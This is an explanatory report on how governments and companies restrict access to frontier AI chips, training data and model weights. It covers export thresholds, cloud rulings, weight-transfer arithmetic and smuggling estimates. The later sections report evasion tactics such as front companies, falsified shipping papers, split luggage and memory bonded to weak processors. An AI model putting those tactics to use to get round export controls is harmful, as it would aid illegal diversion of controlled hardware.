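# Restricting Access to Frontier AI Chips, Data and Model Weights Through Separate Zones and Controlled Access Points

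## What is being controlled, and what makes it a chokepoint?

Access controls on frontier AI are laws, contracts and technical barriers that limit who may obtain or use what is needed to build and run the most capable AI models. Governments impose them to hold back military rivals and to keep people from misusing AI, for example to help design a pathogen or break into a computer network. Companies impose them to protect a costly product. The controls apply to three assets: the specialised chips on which developers train and run models, the data from which models learn, and the model weights, which are the numbers a model has learned by the end of training. Chips are physical objects, while data and weights are information that can be copied and held in several places at once.

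### The inputs and the product

A frontier model has three technical inputs. Data consists of examples such as text, images, computer code and human ratings of a model's answers. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it, written as source code. Compute is the computing power that carries out the procedure, and the chips that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) adds skilled people as a secondary input, because people must gather the data, write the code and keep thousands of chips working together. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

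The link between compute and capability is well documented. The amount of compute developers used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, and Sastry and colleagues put the total rise at 350 million-fold over thirteen years. Better chips explain only part of this growth, because the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. The rest came from buying more chips, which made it more expensive to enter the field.

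In training, a cluster of chips works through the data for weeks or months and adjusts the model's weights as it goes. In inference, which means running the trained model, chips use the finished weights to process one request at a time. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy of the trained model may need only a few dozen. Serving the public takes many more, because many copies have to run at once. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and development, which includes training.

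A shortage of chips is therefore more likely to stop someone from building a new frontier model than from using an existing one. Someone who stole a model's weights could run a copy on a few dozen chips, but could not serve millions of users. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment cannot be enough for the gravest risks, because no regulator could find every copy, and that governments must also monitor development, which needs the most chips.

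### Three terms

A chokepoint is a stage that almost everyone must pass through and that few actors control, so those few can deny access to others. A compartment, or zone, is a country, data centre, network or group of people whose members may use an asset but may not take it outside without permission. An access point is a controlled way for someone outside a compartment to use what is inside without taking possession of it. In AI, the usual access points are a contract with a cloud company, which rents out chips over a network, and a model's online interface.

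### Why compute is easier to govern

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a concentrated industry supplies it.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Buildings on this scale need permits and high-capacity power connections, and they are visible in satellite images. An operator could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra cost. A harder problem is that satellite images do not show what the chips are doing.

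Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect anyone else from it. It is also rivalrous, because a chip running one customer's calculation cannot run another's at the same time. An intruder who hijacks a cluster loses it once the owner notices, but someone who copies a file keeps the copy even after the owner finds out.

Quantifiability means that an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. This argument is weaker in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of the proposals, points out that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, and that none has built an independent technical way to check the figures. A chip count is also only a proxy for danger. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological sequences,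 may do harm with little compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability.

The other inputs and the weights do worse on the same four tests. The grades below are Sastry and colleagues' judgements, not measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
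| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Algorithms most clearly fail as a chokepoint because a discoverer cannot recall a method once it is published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Data is moderately excludable, since owners can keep their collections private, but its sources are too many and too scattered to form a chokepoint. People are hard to measure, and free societies rightly limit how far a state may direct where they work and what they think about.

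Weights are unusual because few organisations can produce a frontier model, so supply is concentrated, yet anyone who obtains the file can copy it at almost no cost. The "medium" rating for excludability covers two situations. A developer can exclude nearly everyone from weights kept on its guarded servers, but nobody from weights it has published.

### The chip supply chain

The fourth property, concentration, varies a good deal from one stage of the industry to the next.

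The first chokepoint is the lithography machine, which uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* puts ASML's output at about 70 a year, at $200 million to $300 million each. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports 17 sold in the third quarter of 2026, few enough for a licensing official to track individually. ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in both 2027 and 2028.

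Chip fabrication depends chiefly on Taiwan's TSMC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 per cent of all contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC. Those figures include chips for phones and household goods, so they understate TSMC's share of production on the advanced processes that AI chips use. No other contract manufacturer has competitive volume using those processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*.

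An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The three firms that matter are SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Kim's *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* (2026) quotes Nvidia's then chief executive as saying that all three had qualified to supply the current generation, HBM4, and puts Micron's share of the HBM market in the mid-teens. CXMT, a Chinese firm, is catching up in ordinary memory. It took 9 per cent of worldwide revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). In Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), a Counterpoint analyst says a key question for the market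 is how far CXMT will use the money from its share offering to expand into HBM.

Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC is again the most important firm, and IDC (2026) reports that the capacity target for its packaging process, CoWoS, has been raised to 125,000 wafers a month. Packaging used to get little attention in discussions of chipmaking, but Counterpoint Research (2026) now ranks the ability to deliver it at scale alongside the manufacturing process as a source of advantage.

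Nvidia and Google lead in AI chip design. Nvidia's chips made up 62.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4 per cent, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. AMD, Amazon and Huawei have smaller shares. The often-repeated figure of over 90 per cent for Nvidia covers only data-centre graphics processors, so it excludes the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

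The chain ends with the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Meta has no cloud business, so it is not part of the market for rented compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead that market, and their customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use.

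### Who can be shut out, and where

Whoever controls a stage has power over a different party. A maker of lithography machines can refuse to supply a chip manufacturer. A manufacturer or a memory firm can refuse a chip designer, a designer can refuse a buyer, and a cloud company can refuse a customer.

EUV machines are the clearest case of denial to a whole country. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block their sale to China, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, and China still has none from ASML. China remains a large customer for less advanced equipment, accounting for 23 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Denial has also given China a reason to build its own EUV machines. Jacobs cites a Reuters report that a Chinese prototype was finished in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had produced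 no working chips at the time of the report. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that a single demonstration machine was possible but that high-volume manufacturing within a decade was unlikely.

Chip design is a much weaker chokepoint against China. TrendForce forecasts that Chinese designs will take nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processor market in 2026, up from 45 per cent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Export controls and Beijing's orders to buy Chinese chips both contributed to this shift. However, the article leaves open whether Chinese vendors can ship enough chips to meet demand. Their production depends on advanced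 fabrication and memory, which are both scarce.

Cloud access controls are best suited to shutting out a particular customer, whatever its country. A provider can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a ban on lithography machines takes years to have an effect and does not remove existing chips. But a customer turned away by one provider can try another or split its work among several, and owners outside the five largest hold 29 per cent of the world's AI compute. Cloud controls also do not reach every developer. Google designs its own chips, owns its data centres and trains its own models, so Google DeepMind does not depend on an outside provider for compute.

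The United States has done the most to use the supply chain as a policy tool, but the leading firms in lithography, fabrication and packaging, and two of the three in memory, are Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean. American controls at those stages therefore depend on persuading or pressing allies. They also depend on manufacturing staying concentrated, and Ansari warns that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls workable is getting shorter.

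### Measuring a chip

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to a given country, person or use. To apply one to chips, officials need a line between the chips it covers and those it leaves alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on commercial technology, relies heavily on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

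TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second, but the bit length is twice as long, so the TPP is about the same. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so its TPP is roughly 36,000.

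TPP measures a chip's speed, whereas developers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. One H100 working at its peak 8-bit rate would need about 160 years to do that many. Ten thousand would need about six days, and somewhat longer in practice because no real run keeps every chip at its peak. TPP also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in how useful they are for training.

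### Four levels of barrier

Governments and companies restrict access to these assets at four levels: countries, data centres, laboratories and users. Governments use export controls to limit where chips and chipmaking machines may go. Data centre operators decide who may rent their chips and can ask what the chips will be used for. Laboratories, the companies and institutes that develop models, guard the weights against outsiders and most of their own staff. Developers can also check the identity of people who use a model through its online interface and refuse some of their requests.

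A single question to Claude, Anthropic's model, involves all four. The user sends it through an account that Anthropic can close. Anthropic holds the weights that produce the answer, but they run on chips owned by Amazon, Google and others, each of which chooses its customers. US licensing rules limit the countries where those owners may install the chips.

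## How does moving a chip differ from moving a model?

Customs officers can stop servers at a port, but someone can send the weights of a model trained on those servers abroad over a network. AI capability crosses borders in four ways: people can ship chips, copy model weights, use chips or a model from abroad, or travel with the knowledge of how to build a model.

| Kind of movement | What crosses the border | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? | Cost to the recipient |
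|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping hardware | Servers weighing hundreds of tonnes | Carriers, customs officers, trade statisticians | Partly: officials can seize the chips if they find them | The price of the chips, up to billions of dollars |
| Copying a file | Signals on a network, or a drive in a bag | Network operators, if they watch outgoing traffic | No: the holder can make more copies | Almost nothing |
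| Remote use | Requests and answers | The provider | Future use, within minutes; past answers, no | A fee per hour or per request |
| People carrying knowledge | A person | Border officials see the traveller but not the knowledge | No | Travel and a salary |

### The arithmetic

The size of a model's file depends on how many numbers, or parameters, it contains and how many bits each one takes up:

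transfer time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ network speed

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second, which many home fibre contracts offer, sending the model takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 gigabits per second it takes 13 minutes. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve these times but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. If a laboratory capped its outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, sending the 8-bit model would take about 93 days.

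The chips that train such a model are much harder to move than its finished weights, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. A standard server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, needs 2,500 of these servers. Together they weigh about 325 tonnes without racks, cables and cooling equipment, or about three loads for a large cargo aircraft.

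Shipping chips abroad also creates records. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, cites Taiwanese trade statistics showing that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Smugglers have to falsify such records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case in which a network moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips under shipping papers that hid their destination. Someone who sends a file abroad fills in no customs declaration, and the transfer doesn't appear in trade statistics.

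Whoever receives the weights still needs chips to run them, though not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s to hold its parameters. In practice that means two servers, which together weigh 260 kilograms and are far easier to hide than 2,500 servers.

### Los Alamos: weights in a briefcase

Developers sometimes move weights by hand. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed security and locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating's 2026 Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the briefcases contained the weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Staff were to install the model on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers.

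OpenAI used a courier because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Exponential View, explains that nobody can download a frontier model onto an isolated government system, so somebody has to carry it in. By the time Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running, Venado had also moved to a classified network.

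The hardware was already there. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, of the same generation as the H100, and fills dozens of cabinets eight feet tall. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, query the model from their desktop computers. The arrangement is a compartment with access points inside it. Isolation keeps the laboratory's weapons data in and makes it harder to send OpenAI's weights out. Vox reports that the move to a secure network also cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using the machine.

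### Malaysia: data in a suitcase

The volume of data was the obstacle when a Chinese AI developer used rented chips in Malaysia to train a model. In early March 2025, four of its engineers flew there from Beijing, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training, according to Huang and Lin, whose article does not name the developer. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

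They flew because they expected an internet transfer to take months. At a steady 1 gigabit per second, 80 terabytes would take about seven and a half days, so an estimate of months implies a usable connection of roughly 100 megabits per second or less. If the journey took a day from door to door, the suitcases moved data as fast as a 7.4-gigabit-per-second connection. The 500 gigabytes of results would take only about 11 hours even at 100 megabits per second, so the company could have sent the finished model home overnight. A luggage search might have caught the training data on its way in, but it would have missed a model sent over the internet.

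The company took its data to chips in Malaysia because getting the chips into China had become harder. Southeast Asian authorities were cracking down on shipments passing through the region to China, and Singapore had accused three people of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up. Engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they could not easily make large changes after leaving China. They split the drives holding the data among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, having used a single piece of luggage the year before. On paper, the customer was a company registered in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors.

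The account comes from people involved in the operation. Malaysia's government was still checking the reports a week later, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). If the account is right, the developer used three of the four kinds of movement by carrying files, renting hardware abroad and sending its own staff. The only shipment of controlled goods was the delivery of the chips to Malaysia. Huang and Lin add that layers of intermediaries made it unclear whether anyone had broken US rules.

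### Remote use and travelling experts

Someone who queries a model over the internet receives very little data. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a terabyte holds about 170 million of them. The weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can see which account sent each request and can close that account.

Renting chips to train a model is different, because the customer ends up with a file of weights they can take away. The provider can refuse the next job, but it cannot recall a model the customer has already downloaded.

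People can pass on training methods in conversation much more easily than model weights. Reading a trillion parameters aloud at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. But an engineer can explain in an afternoon why one training procedure works and another fails, and an improved procedure can reduce the number of chips needed for the next model. Customs officers and network monitors cannot detect that conversation, so governments have tried to regulate it by law.

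### What US law counts as an export

American export rules cover more than goods crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the section of the regulations that sets their scope, defines an export to include:

- a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner", whether by freight, email or suitcase;
- the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a deemed export.

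Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague at the next desk, or describes it aloud, has legally exported it to India. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from the physics laboratory at Stanford, also includes hands-on training with controlled equipment. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, object code (the compiled form of a program that a machine runs) or information already published.

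Cloud computing fits these definitions badly. A 2011 paper from Brookings, a Washington research institute, pointed out that export rules depend on tracking where data goes, while the purpose of cloud services is that customers don't have to track it. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), a law firm's guide, gives the example of an American company that stores technical data with an American provider. The data passes through Germany and ends up on a server in India, perhaps without the company's knowledge.

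A 2016 amendment removed part of the difficulty. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is no longer an export if end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in China or certain other countries. Giving someone the key, knowing that this will release the technology without permission, needs the same authorisation as giving them the technology. The legally important event is therefore when someone becomes able to read the file, wherever it is. A model must be decrypted to run, so the exception would cover weights in storage or in transit but not in use.

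### Three opinions on the cloud

This left open whether an American company exports anything when a foreigner uses its computers. BIS answered that question in three advisory opinions, which are letters applying the rules to facts a company has described.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Non-public software or manuals that the provider sent to help the customer could still count as exports. The provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

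BIS also concluded that a computing provider does not export the results of a customer's calculation, because the main benefit goes to the customer. A customer abroad is not the exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. By this reasoning, a foreign developer could rent chips in Virginia, train a model and download the weights without anyone counting as an exporter.

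An American provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that it would. But the company that asked for the opinion had said it could not see what its customers were running, and a provider in that position will seldom have this knowledge.

In its 2011 opinion, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider was not an exporter, so it made no deemed export when a foreign network administrator on its staff could see a customer's controlled data. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that this misread the concept, since a deemed exporter is by definition someone who has not exported anything in the ordinary sense. Nixon Peabody concluded that responsibility fell on the American customer that had uploaded the data, whatever its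 contract with the provider said.

The third letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning from computing power to software. A foreign user who runs a program on an American server sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. Even a foreign government could use encryption software this way without a licence, although sending it a copy would have required one. BIS warned that technology might still be exported in the process.

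A model's online interface works much like the software in the 2014 letter. For more than a decade, the prevailing reading was that shipping a chip to a Chinese company might need a licence, but letting the company use the chip remotely from Beijing did not. The letters were narrow, and BIS warned in the first that different facts could bring different obligations, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies across the industry relied on them. The Commerce Department departed from the letters twice in 2026. In June it treated online access to two Anthropic models as a release that needed a licence, and in November it issued a rule on rented chips that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a significant exception to the 2009 opinion.

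### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to stop information from leaving the country. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a State Department licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which readers abroad could legally buy, scan and turn back into software.

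Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the licensing rules in court as a restriction on speech. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

BIS's current regulations still reflect parts of the dispute. They cover encryption source code on a disk, unless it is publicly available and meets certain conditions, but not the same code printed in a book. Posting controlled encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach counts as an export unless the owner takes precautions. For some products, these include two checks that someone willing to lie could pass: whether the recipient's internet address ends in something like ".gov" or ".mil", and whether the recipient confirms that no government will use the software.

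As with encryption software, a government cannot recall model weights once even one copy is abroad. A country's rules also bind only people within its reach. Gomes therefore argues that no single country is likely to contain open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The comparison with encryption software is weaker for weights that a developer keeps secret. Programmers abroad could write their own encryption software because the method was short and published. To reproduce a frontier model's weights, they would need more than a description of the model; they would have to train it again, with thousands of chips. Running the model also takes far more hardware. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, but a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, or most of the chip memory in an eight-chip H100 server.

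Printing a model's weights would not get around the rules either. *The classified frontier* mentions that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, printed the weights of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. But a trillion parameters, at 1,000 to a page, would fill two million 500-page books. The argument that printed material is protected speech may also be weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works and nobody reads weights that way. Courts have not yet settled the question.

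The owners' motives also differ. Zimmermann and Bernstein wanted to publish their code, and the government tried to stop them. A company that sells access to a frontier model has commercial reasons to keep the weights secret, so it shares the government's interest in secrecy, at least until it decides to publish them.

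## How well do export controls keep advanced chips inside permitted countries?

American export controls have made advanced chips scarce and expensive in China but have not kept them out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, and about 3 per cent of the world's. Those figures imply that China held only around 9 per cent of the world's AI compute, including smuggled chips. Smuggled chips could also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could order from the manufacturer.

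### How a chip control works

Export controls on chips use a performance threshold. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 for chips that also had fast links to other chips. This covered Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI processor, and everything better. The TPP of Nvidia's H100 is more than three times the threshold.

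A seller needs a licence to send a chip above the threshold to a listed destination, such as China or Russia. For China, BIS generally applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant could justify an exception.

A Chinese company could easily avoid controls based only on destination by having chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad, so BIS added a headquarters test in 2023. If the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, the seller needs a licence wherever the chips are going. The test covers Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Singaporean-owned company with only Chinese customers. Grunewald (2026) notes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that renting chips to Chinese firms in this way was generally legal.

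TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan, so many are sold without entering the United States. US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Shipping these chips from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore requires a US licence.

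### The rules from 2022 to 2025

Nvidia responded to the 2022 threshold with the A800 and H800, versions for China that had slower links but calculated about as fast as the originals. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a test of performance per square millimetre of silicon. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the new rules also applied to countries in the Middle East.

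Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but more memory than an H100. The extra memory helps it run trained models. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before BIS began requiring a licence to export them in April 2025.

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but exempted memory that a packaging firm had already joined to a processor. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* describes brokers who allegedly bond restricted memory to weak processors, ship the packages to China and heat them until the parts separate. The story relies on an unverified account, but the loophole it describes follows from the rule, which classifies a package by its processor.

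The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most complete attempt yet to divide the world into compute zones. It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies | Almost unlimited for companies based there |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia and India | A cap for each country of about 790 million TPP over 2025–2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s |
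| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

A cloud company based in the first tier could exceed a country's cap if it met security standards. It had to keep at least three quarters of its AI compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. A buyer in the second tier could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without the order counting toward the cap, so a smuggler could have ordered more through several front companies.

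The caps were never tested because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. Reuters reports that the gap let data centres multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips.

### Licensed sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips. Mondaq (2026) sets out what an applicant has to do:

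- have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips;
- certify that the total TPP going to China is less than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from them;
- submit the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and identify remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

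The easier review covers only exports from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the US government collects its share through a 25 per cent import tariff that took effect in the same week as the policy change.

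Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with military backing, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips.

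Very few of the H200s approved for China seem to have arrived. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of them, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, less than 5 per cent of the number approved. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. Chinese import restrictions may be part of the reason, since Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions on that chip in July 2025.

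### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the controls cost American companies sales and strengthen their rivals. He put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). He argues that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep depending on them, while those who can't will buy from Chinese firms and so fund their improvement. The White House adopted a similar argument in 2025. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said America would have lost if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years.

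Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). He expects Beijing to build up its own industry whatever Washington sells. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance and that Beijing restricts foreign firms as its own become more capable.

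Supporters of the controls also point to how little AI compute Chinese firms can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats Huawei's lag as evidence that the controls work. It calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028. Companies applied to sell China more than three million H200s in six months.

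Huang is right that the controls have reduced Nvidia's sales, but the claim that selling chips would keep China dependent on them is much weaker, because Beijing rejected the H20 when it was available. The controls may still have led Chinese firms to invest faster than they otherwise would have, but a memory shortage has so far limited what that investment can produce.

### How many chips get through?

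Estimates of smuggling rest on a few dozen reported cases and much extrapolation. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times, drawing each uncertain number at random. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the second, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy large batches from server makers and send some of the chips on to China.

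Epoch AI covers the period through 2025 and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip can count as more than one. It approaches the total from two directions:

- **Chips leaving legitimate trade.** Publicly alleged diversions come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this for doubtful allegations and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The result is about 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
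- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

A weighted blend of the two gives 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, guided by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than those crimes.

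The newsletter ChinaTalk's central estimate was 452,000 H100-equivalents. Its analyst started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI also used CNAS's numbers for its count of vendors, so the three estimates are not independent. All three would be wrong if the reporting on Chinese vendors in 2024 was misleading.

Customs data are also consistent with large-scale chip smuggling from Malaysia to China. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have to lie about the chips when they ship them out of Malaysia, but importers have less reason to hide them because selling them is legal in China. The gap of about $3 billion could also reflect differences in how the two countries classify and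 value the same goods.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, without publishing its method. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into about 2.1 million H200s by assuming that the figure includes only the 700 watts each chip draws. A working cluster needs more power than that, for example 1.25 kilowatts per chip in a cluster of 20,000 H100s. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for about 1.2 million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range.

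Counts of documented shipments are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched commercial records and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. It counted only chips named in the paperwork, and smugglers rarely name them, so it considers its total almost certainly too low.

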